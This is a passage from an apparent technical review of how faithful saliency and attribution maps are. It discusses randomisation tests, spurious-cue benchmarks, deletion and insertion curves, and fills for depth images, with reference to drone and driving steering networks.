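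In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained recognisable after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of Inception v3, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar. But when they kept positive and negative scores apart, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. This is a strong reason to display signs when explaining a turn rate, because taking absolute values discards the part of the map that depended most on what the network had learned.

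The outlines survive partly because both methods multiply by the image. Adebayo and colleagues also analyzed a network with a single convolutional layer to show why even an untrained network can produce outlines. In that network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern stays the same across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out. The researchers also compared several methods' maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no trained model, and they looked very similar. Depth images of a stone on open ground are close to the worst case for this problem.

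Grad-CAM can pass the randomisation test and still fail on the masked network because the two tests check different properties. Randomising the later layers changes the weight that Grad-CAM gives to each feature map, so its output changes. But Grad-CAM applies each weight to the whole feature map, including cells that the later layers ignore, so its output can depend heavily on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong place. Whether Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test also depends on the measure of similarity. On structural similarity, which compares small patches of two images, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

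### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can determine the result of a sanity check. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network may respond most strongly to it. A correct map of a trained network should mark the digit too. The two maps would then be similar even if the saliency method is good.

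They designed tasks that avoid this. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. In another, they placed two small photographs in one image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of categories. Guided backpropagation now passed. Its maps marked the object that determined the answer and differed clearly from a random network's. Plain gradients did equally well.

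Yona and Greenfeld present example maps but no score, so they show that guided backpropagation can work, but not how often. That is enough to undermine a blanket rejection of the method. Their second conclusion seems more important for anyone choosing a method: if most methods pass on a well-designed task, passing is little evidence of which is better. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), for example, randomised all the weights of a simple network trained on synthetic images, and every method it compared passed.

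Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using randomisation tests to rank methods. Guided backpropagation did much worse than gradients on the randomisation test, but much better when they blurred the highest-scoring patches and measured how the output changed. They give two reasons for the mismatch.

The first problem is that noise scores well. Two maps of random noise have almost no structural similarity, so a method that ignored the network and produced fresh noise each time would get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage unrelated to accuracy.

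Second, randomising the top layers of a network leaves some of its behaviour in place, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. A test that demands a completely different map would penalise faithful methods. If the early layers do not respond to a lake surface, the later layers cannot respond to it either, so the lake should be dark in the map both before and after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, a network of this type, its scores for the 1,000 categories remained strongly correlated with the original ones.

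They accept that a map should change when the model's behaviour changes, and recommend the test only as a pass-or-fail check. They also suggest refinements, such as ignoring pixels that the early layers don't respond to, but concede that these are hard to define in general or have to be tailored to one architecture. They cite earlier work in which Integrated Gradients passed the test once researchers kept the signs of its scores.

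Researchers still use the original randomisation test. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a crop-disease classifier, reports that Grad-CAM's maps became nearly uniform when the network's final stages were randomised. This shows that the maps depend on those stages but, given the masked VGG16 result, it cannot show that they mark the right part of the leaf.

### Cues that a network has to use

An experimenter can also put a cue into the training images and check whether the maps highlight it, but the network might not use the cue. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained networks on specially made images and reported that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) dispute the benchmark's expected answer, which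 is a high score for a foreground object that goes with the label, because a network could do the whole task from the background.

They found a similar problem in a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on it was accurate whether it received only the animal or only the background. It behaved like the either-cue controller, so a correct map would not necessarily mark the background alone.

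Zhou and colleagues took photographs of two bird species and gave each photograph one of two labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered part of every photograph that had one particular label, by adding a watermark, blurring, changing the brightness, shifting the colours or adding noise. A network could therefore beat guessing only by using the alteration.

They trained 100 networks this way, and 70 per cent of them reached an accuracy above 95 per cent. For these, they calculated the share of each map's total absolute score that fell within the region where an alteration could occur. This share should have been close to 100 per cent, because the networks used almost nothing outside that region.

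None of the five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent of its score in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image. A map with equal scores everywhere would have had 40 per cent there. SHAP's performance depended strongly on the type of alteration.

The measure penalises methods whose maps contain faint noise. Suppose a watermark covers 2 per cent of the image and its pixels score 20 times as high as the others. It would be by far the brightest thing on the map but have only 29 per cent of the total score. An engineer would probably notice it, so the low percentages don't prove that people would miss the cue. They do show that one cannot read the scores as shares of responsibility.

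Other results are harder to excuse. Zhou and colleagues computed maps at several points during training, when accuracy could rise only if the model used the cue more. SHAP's score for watermarks rose steadily with accuracy, but the trend was weak or erratic for the other combinations of method and cue. They also varied how visible the cues were, and SHAP was better at finding watermarks when they were more prominent. This limits its value for debugging, since people are more likely to spot a prominent watermark without help.

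For a further 120 networks, Zhou and colleagues varied how well the birds predicted the label. The cue's share of the attribution should fall as the birds become more predictive. With SHAP, it fell for watermarks but not for the other alterations, even though SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values, which they used to derive the expected range.

### When the cause is something missing

The methods often did better on photographs with a watermark than on those without one. A network can learn to assign the second label when there is no watermark, and a correct map of an unmarked photograph should then highlight the empty place where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME can easily hide a watermark but has no way to add a missing one.

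*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which training images of sheep had a red square in the corner and test images did not. The classifier relied on the square to identify sheep and often misclassified sheep without it as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, which would lead a reader to conclude that something about the animal caused the error, when the cause was the missing square. The paper's own method, which traces a prediction back to influential training images and the pixels within them, did mark the square.

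Missing features matter even more in obstacle avoidance, because the most dangerous command is often to keep going when the network has failed to respond to an obstacle. If a drone learned to brake only for trees with shadows, it would fail to brake under a cloudy sky because the shadow was missing. Grad-CAM could easily highlight the tree in that frame, and an engineer might take this as proof that the network had responded to the tree.

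### Cues that the user doesn't suspect

Experimenters know which signals they planted in the training images, but an engineer with a new drone does not know in advance which irrelevant features its model may use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested four attribution methods with this difference in mind. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after giving the training images of one category a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

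To confirm that a network used the cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other categories and counted how many switched to the category associated with the cue. They called a network spurious if more than 85 per cent switched, and normal if, for every cue, fewer than 10 per cent did. Anyone who suspects a particular cue can run this test without an attribution map, and it gives a clearer result than the maps did.

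The next table shows the structural similarity between the maps of tagged hand X-rays and an ideal map that marks only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Network that uses the tag | Network that hardly reacts to the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
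| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked a tag that the network used (first column), but they also tended to mark a tag that made little difference (second column). An engineer who saw a bright tag would therefore have little basis for deciding whether the network used it. On the dog photographs, gradient maps resembled the ideal map more closely for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71), though some of this similarity may come from the gradient and ideal maps both being dark over most of the image. None of the methods reliably revealed that a network depended on the blurred background.

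Maps of images without the tag did not reveal the problem either, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. For the same reason, if an engineer checks a drone's network only on footage from overcast days, no map will show that the network uses shadows.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who saw no explanations gave the spurious networks a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave them a median of 3, whether or not the experimenters had warned them about possible spurious cues. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the spurious networks. The only group that did, with a median of 2, had received the warning and saw scores for named concepts, produced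 by a method called TCAV, instead of heat maps.

Adebayo and colleagues' results look much worse than those of Ribeiro and colleagues' snow experiment, in which LIME's maps helped most of the students suspect that the model was using snow as a cue. The prominence of the snow may explain the difference. Adebayo and colleagues also did not test LIME or SHAP, so their results do not directly contradict Ribeiro's.

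*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the negative conclusion is. It proposes another way to compare explanations from spurious and normal networks, and according to its title, some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Such a comparison can show that the explanations contain information about the fault, but an engineer who has no clean copy of the network to compare with may still be unable to extract it.

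Results from 2026 are mixed. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts images into groups according to whether a spurious cue makes them easy to classify, then checks the grouping with a version of Grad-CAM. For the easy groups, the maps marked the water behind waterbirds and the coloured stickers beside skin lesions. For the hard groups, they marked the bird and the lesion. These cues were large, visible and already known to the researchers. The paper left out two datasets whose cues, such as the colour of a digit, do not occupy a region that a map could mark.

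*Feature salience* (2026) compared five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, with an edge filter and the raw image, neither of which uses the model. It concludes that how prominent a feature is, rather than how informative it is for the task, drives the explanations. Adebayo and colleagues suspected this weakness in 2018, and the paper now reports it in experiments where the informative features are known.

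### What carries over to avoidance models

None of these experiments used a network that controls a vehicle or aircraft. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) comes closest, applying the randomisation tests to networks that locate objects in images. An engineer therefore has to work out which results should still hold when the network outputs a speed or a turn rate.

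Faults that follow from a method's formula should carry over to any network with the same structure. Grad-CAM's averaging could therefore highlight unused regions in PilotNet, though not in He and colleagues' drone network. The tendency to mark outlines should also carry over, because it comes from convolutional layers and from multiplying by the image, not from having categories as output.

The percentages should not carry over to depth images. They come from photographs of birds, dogs and bones, and Zhou and colleagues' results varied strongly between cues even on the same photographs. Depth images have no watermarks or colour shifts, though they have their own artefacts, such as missing readings on glass. These studies don't show whether SHAP would put 69 per cent of its score on a cue in a depth image, or much more or much less.

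Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers first train a model that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it. An engineer could easily do this with a network that learns from recorded driving by shuffling the steering values among the frames, then pasting a small mark into each frame at a position that encodes its new steering value. A network that accurately predicted the steering values for marked frames it had not seen would have to be using the mark. The engineer could also easily adapt the masked-network test by cutting the connections from one side of PilotNet's final grid and retraining the network.

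Some marks should lower the command and others raise it, because a method that ends in a ReLU might find only those that raise it. The engineer should also score the maps of frames without the mark, since the classifiers' maps were least reliable for those frames. A drone that learned by trial and error has no recorded commands to shuffle, so the engineer would have to add the cue through the simulator. Tests of models with a memory, several cameras or a speed input would need known answers for those inputs too.

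A dry run tests the method on a stand-in for the real network, which may use its input differently. People can also deliberately build models whose explanations mislead, so a successful dry run is weak evidence about a network from an untrusted supplier. For the network that will fly, the engineer has to rely on tests that need no known answer, and these can also be wrong. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses a controlled setting where the correct maps are known to find out which of those tests agree best with them. No one appears to have done the same for a steering or flight command.

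## Tests that remove or move parts of the image

An engineer who doesn't know which parts of the image drive the decision can still test a map by changing the parts it highlights and seeing how much the network's command changes. This takes only a few runs of the deployed network. The hard part is choosing the replacement pixels, because the network may react to them.

### Deletion and insertion curves

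A deletion test replaces regions of an image with a fill value one at a time, from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and records the command after each replacement. An insertion test starts with an image made up entirely of the fill and restores the regions in the same order. If the map is right, the command should change quickly in both tests. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the tests for image classifiers in 2018, and Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) adapted them to continuous outputs in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*.

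Let $F_0$ be the command for the starting image and $F_k$ the command after k of the n regions have changed. The area under the curve is

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{F_{k-1}+F_k}{2}$$

Suppose a drone turns right at 20 degrees per second, and four regions of its depth image contribute 12, 6, 2 and 0 of that. With all four filled, it flies straight. Deleting the regions from largest contribution to smallest gives commands of 20, 8, 2, 0 and 0. Plotted against the fraction of regions deleted, these have an area of 5 under the curve. The reverse order gives 20, 20, 18, 12 and 0, with an area of 15. Inserting the regions from largest to smallest gives 0, 12, 18, 20 and 20, also with an area of 15. A good map therefore has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

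*READ* (2026), a paper on explaining video models, points out that inserting regions in one order produces the same images as deleting them in the opposite order. This is why the two areas are both 15.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learn to Rank* that both tests use only the order of the scores. A map with scores of 12, 6, 2 and 0 would do as well as one with scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1, so a good result doesn't confirm the sizes of the scores.

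An area is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *AgroVisNet* reports insertion areas of 0.932 and 0.925, out of a maximum of 1, for two versions of Grad-CAM tested on 200 crop-disease images. Restoring the pixels in random order scored 0.902.

Commands that can be positive or negative need a different measure. If two trees contribute 20 degrees per second in opposite directions, a drone flies straight between them. The command is 0 both for the original image and with everything filled, so there is no overall drop to measure. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's weather and climate, plots the absolute change in the output instead. This works if the contributions have the same sign, but it can favor a worse map if they have opposite signs. In the two-tree example, a map that correctly ranks both trees first produces changes of 0, 20, 0, 0 and 0, with an area of 5.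 A map that wrongly ranks one tree last produces changes of 0, 20, 20, 20 and 0, and its larger area of 15 makes it look better.

Hama and colleagues avoid this by ordering the regions by signed score. They run the test twice, first in the order that should raise the output fastest and then in the order that should lower it fastest, and measure the area between each curve and a straight line joining its ends. For the two trees, the curves are 0, 20, 20, 20, 0 and 0, −20, −20, −20, 0. Each curve is an average of 15 away from its line, so the map gets credit for finding both trees. When they compared six attribution methods this way, KernelSHAP did best overall, and Integrated Gradients did nearly as well with much less computation. Their data were tables of house prices and particle collisions, so the ranking may not hold for camera images.

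### Sufficient and necessary regions

Insertion tests whether the top-ranked regions are sufficient to produce the command, and deletion tests whether they are necessary for it. For the either-cue controller, the tree and its shadow are each sufficient for the turn of 20 degrees per second, but neither is necessary, so deleting one region at a time leaves the turn unchanged and misses both cues. Deleting regions cumulatively does find the cues, provided the map ranks both near the top.

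The table shows three maps of an image that also contains ground and sky, which this controller ignores.

| Order of regions | Commands during deletion | Deletion area | Commands during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, shadow, ground, sky | 20, 20, 0, 0, 0 | 7.5 | 0, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 17.5 |
| Tree, ground, sky, shadow | 20, 20, 20, 20, 0 | 17.5 | 0, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 17.5 |
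| Ground, sky, tree, shadow | 20, 20, 20, 20, 0 | 17.5 | 0, 0, 0, 20, 20 | 7.5 |

The second map misses the shadow, yet it has the best possible insertion area and the worst possible deletion area. An engineer who ran only the insertion test would accept this map and not expect the drone to swerve at a shadow with no tree. If a controller needs both cues to turn, hiding either one stops the turn, so deleting cues one at a time finds both. Inserting them one at a time finds neither, because a single cue doesn't produce a turn.

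Hama and colleagues prove that random orders match the straight line on average if the regions contribute independently, but not if they interact. For the either-cue controller, random orders have an average deletion area of about 14.2, while the area under the line is 10. An engineer therefore has to run random orders instead of assuming that they would follow the line. Hama and colleagues also show that ordering regions by their exact Shapley values doesn't always give the best area, so SHAP can score worse than another method on this test even when its Shapley values are exact.

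Insertion has two further weaknesses. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that it tended to favour broad maps and ranked methods differently from deletion. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a network may produce the same output from the partly filled image through different internal computations. The test then shows that the restored pixels are enough to produce the command, but not that the network relied on them in the original image.

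### Moving PilotNet's highlighted regions

Bojarski and colleagues tested their maps of PilotNet, which they had made with VisualBackProp, by moving parts of the image instead of filling them:

1. They selected every pixel whose saliency was above a threshold.
2. They expanded the selected regions by 30 pixels, because cells in the later feature maps respond to a wider area than the map shows. They chose this distance by trial.
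3. They shifted the expanded regions left or right by various distances, kept the rest of the image in place and recorded the steering value.
4. They repeated this with only the background shifted, and again with the whole image shifted.

For each shift, they reported the median change in steering over 200 images. Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the distance, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. They concluded that their method finds the regions that matter most for steering.

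This test suits a steering network well because shifting the whole image roughly imitates a car that has drifted sideways in its lane. PilotNet's training included images altered to look this way, with the steering corrected to bring the car back, which Tampuu and colleagues describe as a common way to teach lane keeping. The whole-image shift is therefore a useful baseline, since it shows how strongly PilotNet reacts to a change it has learned to handle. Moving either the background or the rest of the image creates an artificial seam along the same boundary, so the seam alone is unlikely to explain why one shift mattered much more than the other.

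The main weakness is that Bojarski and colleagues report no comparison with shifting random regions of the same area and shape, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the regions' size. Expanding a region by 30 pixels in every direction turns a line one pixel wide into a band 61 pixels wide, and they don't report how much of the image the expanded regions covered. If they covered most of the road, moving them would change the steering a lot even if the original map had been only roughly right.

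The test also moved all the highlighted regions together, so it does not show which of them affected the steering. Lane markings could have caused the entire change while the parked cars and roadside bushes that moved with them had no effect. Bojarski and colleagues say PilotNet learned to use bushes and unusual vehicles, but to test this they would need to move a bush or a vehicle on its own. For obstacle avoidance, the engineer wants to know whether the vehicle itself affected the steering. Because the reported changes are medians, they could be the same even if the steering had hardly changed in almost half of the images.

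Even so, this is better evidence than any of the six sets of published drone and driving maps, because it measures what the network's command depends on.

### Images unlike any in the training data

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much a classifier's accuracy falls simply because altered images are unfamiliar to it. The researchers replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs then got only 0.5 per cent right, compared with 76.68 per cent on unaltered ones. A new classifier trained on photographs altered the same way got 63.53 per cent right. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information, and about five sixths of the first classifier's drop came from the unfamiliarity of the images.

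Their remedy, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image and trains new networks on the altered images. If accuracy falls sharply, the map found informative pixels. They removed between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels, trained five networks at each level and compared each attribution method with a random ranking and an edge filter. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients, did much better, but ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map.

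ROAR has a serious limitation for investigating a particular drone, because it tests a retrained network instead of the deployed one. Suppose the deployed network uses trees and ignores their shadows. If an engineer removes the trees from the training images, a new network can learn to steer by the shadows, and its accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR would then give a poor score to a map that had correctly marked the trees. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. ROAR therefore measures which pixels contain information about the right command, and these may not be the ones the deployed network uses.

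Retraining creates another problem that is especially relevant to steering. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task where a network must tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the test blanks it out, but the retrained network can learn the answer from the position of the blank patch. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. The same would happen if an avoidance model learned to steer right whenever there was a blank patch on the left.

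Their alternative, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, which makes the shape of the removed region harder to detect. They found that, with this fill, skipping the retraining did not significantly change the results and reduced the computation by up to 99 per cent. The ranking of methods also depended much less on whether the test removed the most or the least relevant pixels first. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias towards blurry maps, which could favour Grad-CAM's coarse maps.

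Papers from 2026 do not agree on a replacement. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, the choice of fill changed which of the two best methods ranked first in the deletion test. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that such tests are too sensitive to arbitrary design choices for their rankings of methods to be trusted. Other papers keep the tests but add safeguards. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) runs ROAD in both orders and tests whether the top 10 or 20 per cent of pixels are sufficient. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) generates a new version of the input without the content in question and compares the effect with that of deleting the same amount at random.

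Schinagl and colleagues instead train a network to produce maps with good areas under the deletion and insertion curves. Such maps may be useful, but good results on these two measures are not independent evidence of faithfulness, because the training optimised for them directly. An engineer would need to check the maps with a different test, or at least with a fill that the training did not use.

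### Comparison with random masks

The simplest safeguard is to also hide random parts of the image and subtract their average effect. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Navigation Decisions*, did this for models that steer a robot through a building by following written instructions. At each step, the model gives every available action a probability and chooses one. They masked the highlighted regions, measured how much the negative logarithm of the chosen action's probability rose, and subtracted the average rise for random masks. A positive score means that hiding the highlighted regions lowered that probability more than hiding random regions did on average.

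They tested a navigation model called NaVILA on two collections of instructions, R2R and RxR. The table gives the corrected scores multiplied by 100.

| Attribution method | R2R | RxR |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues' method | 31.98 | 28.46 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.66 | 27.83 |
| TAM | 14.92 | 23.32 |
| DEX-AR | 14.54 | 21.13 |

TAM and DEX-AR are methods for models that combine images and language. With natural logarithms, a score of 31.98 means that the action's probability was typically about 27 per cent lower than after a random mask. Grad-CAM's score of 17.66 corresponds to a reduction of about 16 per cent. All four methods beat the random masks, so each found regions that mattered to some extent.

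The new method's lead is large on R2R but only 0.63 on RxR, and Yao and colleagues give no error ranges to show whether the smaller lead could be due to chance. They also don't state how many random masks they used, how large the masks were or what filled them. Size matters because a compact mask over a doorway hides the whole doorway, while the same number of scattered pixels would hide very little of any object. Their overall score combines the masking results with how well the maps match objects relevant to the instructions, but that match measures plausibility, so only the masking scores are evidence about faithfulness.

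For a continuous command F, the same correction would be

$$\Delta=\big|F(x)-F(x_{\text{marked}})\big|-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big|F(x)-F(x_{\text{random},r})\big|$$

where $x_{\text{marked}}$ is the image with the highlighted region covered and each $x_{\text{random},r}$ has a random region covered. If covering the highlighted region changes the turn rate by 12 degrees per second and random regions change it by 5 on average, the corrected effect is 7. Subtracting the average removes only the usual effect of a mask, though. If the fill looks like an obstacle to the network, its effect may depend on where the mask falls, and the random masks may not reproduce this.

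### What a fill means in a depth image

Any value used to fill part of a depth image puts a surface at some distance, whereas a grey patch on a colour photograph looks strange but has no definite meaning. For example, a controller might turn right at a rate that depends on the nearest surface to its left. The rate in degrees per second is 24 divided by the distance in metres, up to a maximum of 20. If a tree on the left is 2 metres away and the open space beside it has a depth of 10 metres, the controller turns at 12 degrees per second.

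| Fill | Turn rate with the tree covered | Turn rate with the open space covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 metres | 20 | 20 |
| The region's own average | 12 | 12 |
| 5 metres | 4.8 | 12 |
| 10 metres | 2.4 | 12 |

Filling with zero adds an obstacle touching the camera, so the tree and the open space appear equally important, and covering the tree makes the drone turn harder. Filling with 10 metres removes the tree and gives a sensible result for it. But no fill in the table removes the open space without putting an obstacle there, so an engineer testing a network that steers towards gaps has to block the gap to test it.

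Zero can also mean that the camera has no reading. *ReFusion* (2019), a paper on mapping rooms, notes that common depth cameras return zero for surfaces that are out of range or that they cannot measure, such as reflective ones. The obstacle-aware robot arm in *ObstaDiff* (2026) receives depth values scaled from 0 to 1, with missing readings set to 0. A black patch might therefore mean "very close", "too far away" or "unknown", depending on the camera and the training data. Some systems invert the scale, so black means far away.

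Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026), in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?*, measured how much these choices matter for simulated robot arms picking up a cube using colour and depth images. In the three types of network they trained, replacing the depth image with a uniform one at that frame's median distance lowered success rates by 40.4, 34.9 and 51.8 percentage points. The networks then scored 30.5, 24.9 and 41.8 points below similar networks that had never received depth. Rasool and colleagues suggest that about three quarters of the apparent reliance on depth may have been a reaction to unfamiliar input. Some of it could also be because the networks trained with depth had learned to use the colour images less.

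Substituting a depth image from another scene lowered the success rates by only 8.1, 29.8 and 33.2 points. This fill is more realistic, but it gives the network false information about where the cube is, so the drop still doesn't measure only the effect of missing information. With an avoidance model, a uniform image at the median distance would represent a wall across the whole view, and an image from another flight could show a nonexistent tree in the drone's path.

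Very small gaps in the data can also have large effects. Rasool and colleagues randomly removed 0.5 per cent of the depth readings given to the networks trained on complete depth images, about as many pixels as an 8 by 8 block in a 128 by 128 image. Success fell by 3.6, 6.4 and 10.1 points. A deletion test that marked pixels as missing could therefore record a substantial effect almost anywhere in the image, whatever was there.

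Rasool and colleagues also gave their networks a second image, called a validity mask, that marked which readings were missing. When the mask marked readings as missing, networks trained with missing readings largely ignored the depth image, even if the researchers had filled the gaps with plausible values. An engineer who fills part of a depth image should therefore mark those pixels as valid, because otherwise the test measures how the network reacts to a sensor fault.

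### Choosing fills and controls

The best fill is the actual background behind the obstacle, and the other options are useful for narrower questions. A simulator can render the same view without the tree, and the engineer can then copy over only the pixels from the area the tree covered. Outside a simulator, a map of the surroundings can sometimes supply the background, much as *ReFusion* fills missing readings with distances calculated from its model of the room.

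| Fill for a depth image | What it may represent | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Background from a simulator or map | The scene without the obstacle | First choice for testing an obstacle |
| Estimate from neighbouring pixels | Background continuing behind the obstacle | Small or thin obstacles, covered completely |
| Greatest distance in the training data | Open space | Obstacles seen against the sky or a distant background |
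| A distance typical of obstacles in training | A new obstacle | Testing a gap by closing it |
| Depth from other frames | Realistic but possibly misleading scenery | A second opinion, averaged over many frames |
| Zero | A touching surface or a missing reading | Testing sensor faults |
| The region's own average | Much the same obstacle | None for testing an obstacle |

Estimating the missing depth from neighbouring pixels works only if the mask covers the whole obstacle and a narrow margin around it. Suppose a tree trunk is 2 metres away in front of a wall 8 metres away. If the mask covers the whole trunk, the fill continues the wall, but if it covers only the left half, the fill slopes from 8 metres to 2 and creates a surface that doesn't exist. Filling with the greatest distance works poorly on the ground, where the fill could look like a pit. A network that generates the missing depth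 could give a more realistic fill, but it can invent obstacles. In *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026), an audit attributed 49.3 per cent of the extra occupied space from such a network to false obstacles in free space.

The fill also has to match what the network normally receives. *Learning to Jump from Pixels* (2021) limits its legged robot's depth readings to between 0.1 and 1 metre before they reach the controller. Open space therefore appears as 1 metre, and a 10-metre fill inserted after that step would be a value the controller had never received.

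An engineer should repeat the test with at least one other reasonable fill and distrust a result that depends on the choice. Each test should also include random masks with the same size and shape as the highlighted region. Some of these should cover other sharp jumps in depth, because masks that mostly fall on empty sky would make almost any map look good. If masking the highlighted region changes the command more than any of 99 such masks does, the result is unlikely to be luck. A map made by an edge filter and one that marks the centre of the image are also useful controls, because many obstacles have sharp outlines and appear in the middle of the view.

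Finally, the engineer should cover each highlighted object alone, then in combination with the others, and record the sign of every change. Covering only one object at a time would miss cues that can replace each other, and a single test of all the regions together would leave the same uncertainty as PilotNet's test. Six candidate objects give 64 combinations, which a network that issues ten commands per second can process in less than seven seconds.

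## Tests that change the scene and let the model act

In a simulator, an engineer can delete a tree from the scene instead of painting over its pixels, so nobody has to guess what belongs in the gap. The drone can also keep flying, so the test can show whether a changed command leads to a crash.

### Changing objects instead of pixels

A tree's position affects the pixels, the pixels affect the command, and the command affects where the drone takes its next image. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) points out that saliency methods change the pixels directly. This can create an image that no arrangement of objects would produce, and the network's response to it may reveal little about how it responds to real scenes. If the experimenter moves the objects instead, the image still comes from a possible scene.

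Atrey and colleagues sort changes by what they alter. A distortion, such as a grey patch, changes only the pixels. A semantics-preserving change alters the scene but keeps the thing under test. For example, mirroring a forest moves a tree to the other side but doesn't remove it. A fat-hand change alters more than the tester intended. For example, deleting a tree to test whether a drone responds to its trunk also removes the tree's shadow.

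A simulator lets the engineer remove the trunk and the shadow separately, though it doesn't isolate a cause by itself. The result supports a claim about objects but can't identify the pixels that the network used. If the drone stops turning when the trunk is gone, it may have been responding to the bark, the outline or the jump in depth.

### How researchers had used saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed how researchers explain agents that learn by trial and error. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims that relied on saliency maps, all from 11 papers about Atari video games. In every claim, the researchers took bright areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

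One of the untested claims, about a task close to obstacle avoidance, was that an agent crossing a road correctly ignored distant cars and focused on the more dangerous ones nearby. By contrast, researchers who suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorised its route tested this by adding a pellet beside the route. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated its moves from training, which a heat map could not have shown.

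Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed pattern:

*{objects} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}*

For a drone, this might become "trees are salient, so the network has learned to recognise trunks, resulting in a turn away from the nearest one". The claim is wrong if the highlight and the turn don't both switch sides when an engineer mirrors the scene.

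### Three claims about two games

To test such claims, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which experimenters can set the position of every object. They trained convolutional networks to play two of the games and made saliency maps with three methods. One used gradients, another blurred small regions, and the third covered whole objects and measured the change in the network's output.

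In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. According to a well-known account, trained agents dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball into it, and the saliency maps did highlight the area around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks and the tunnel sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

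The tunnel's brightness therefore depended on its position, so a bright tunnel in one frame is poor evidence that the agent has a general skill at finding tunnels. But the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. If the agent had learned to use tunnels only on one side, the changing maps could have been faithful.

Amidar is a maze game with enemies, and the agent's maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. Each change affected how many points the agent earned, typically because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the displayed score stayed close to its pattern in normal play. For the maps that covered objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change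 in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274.

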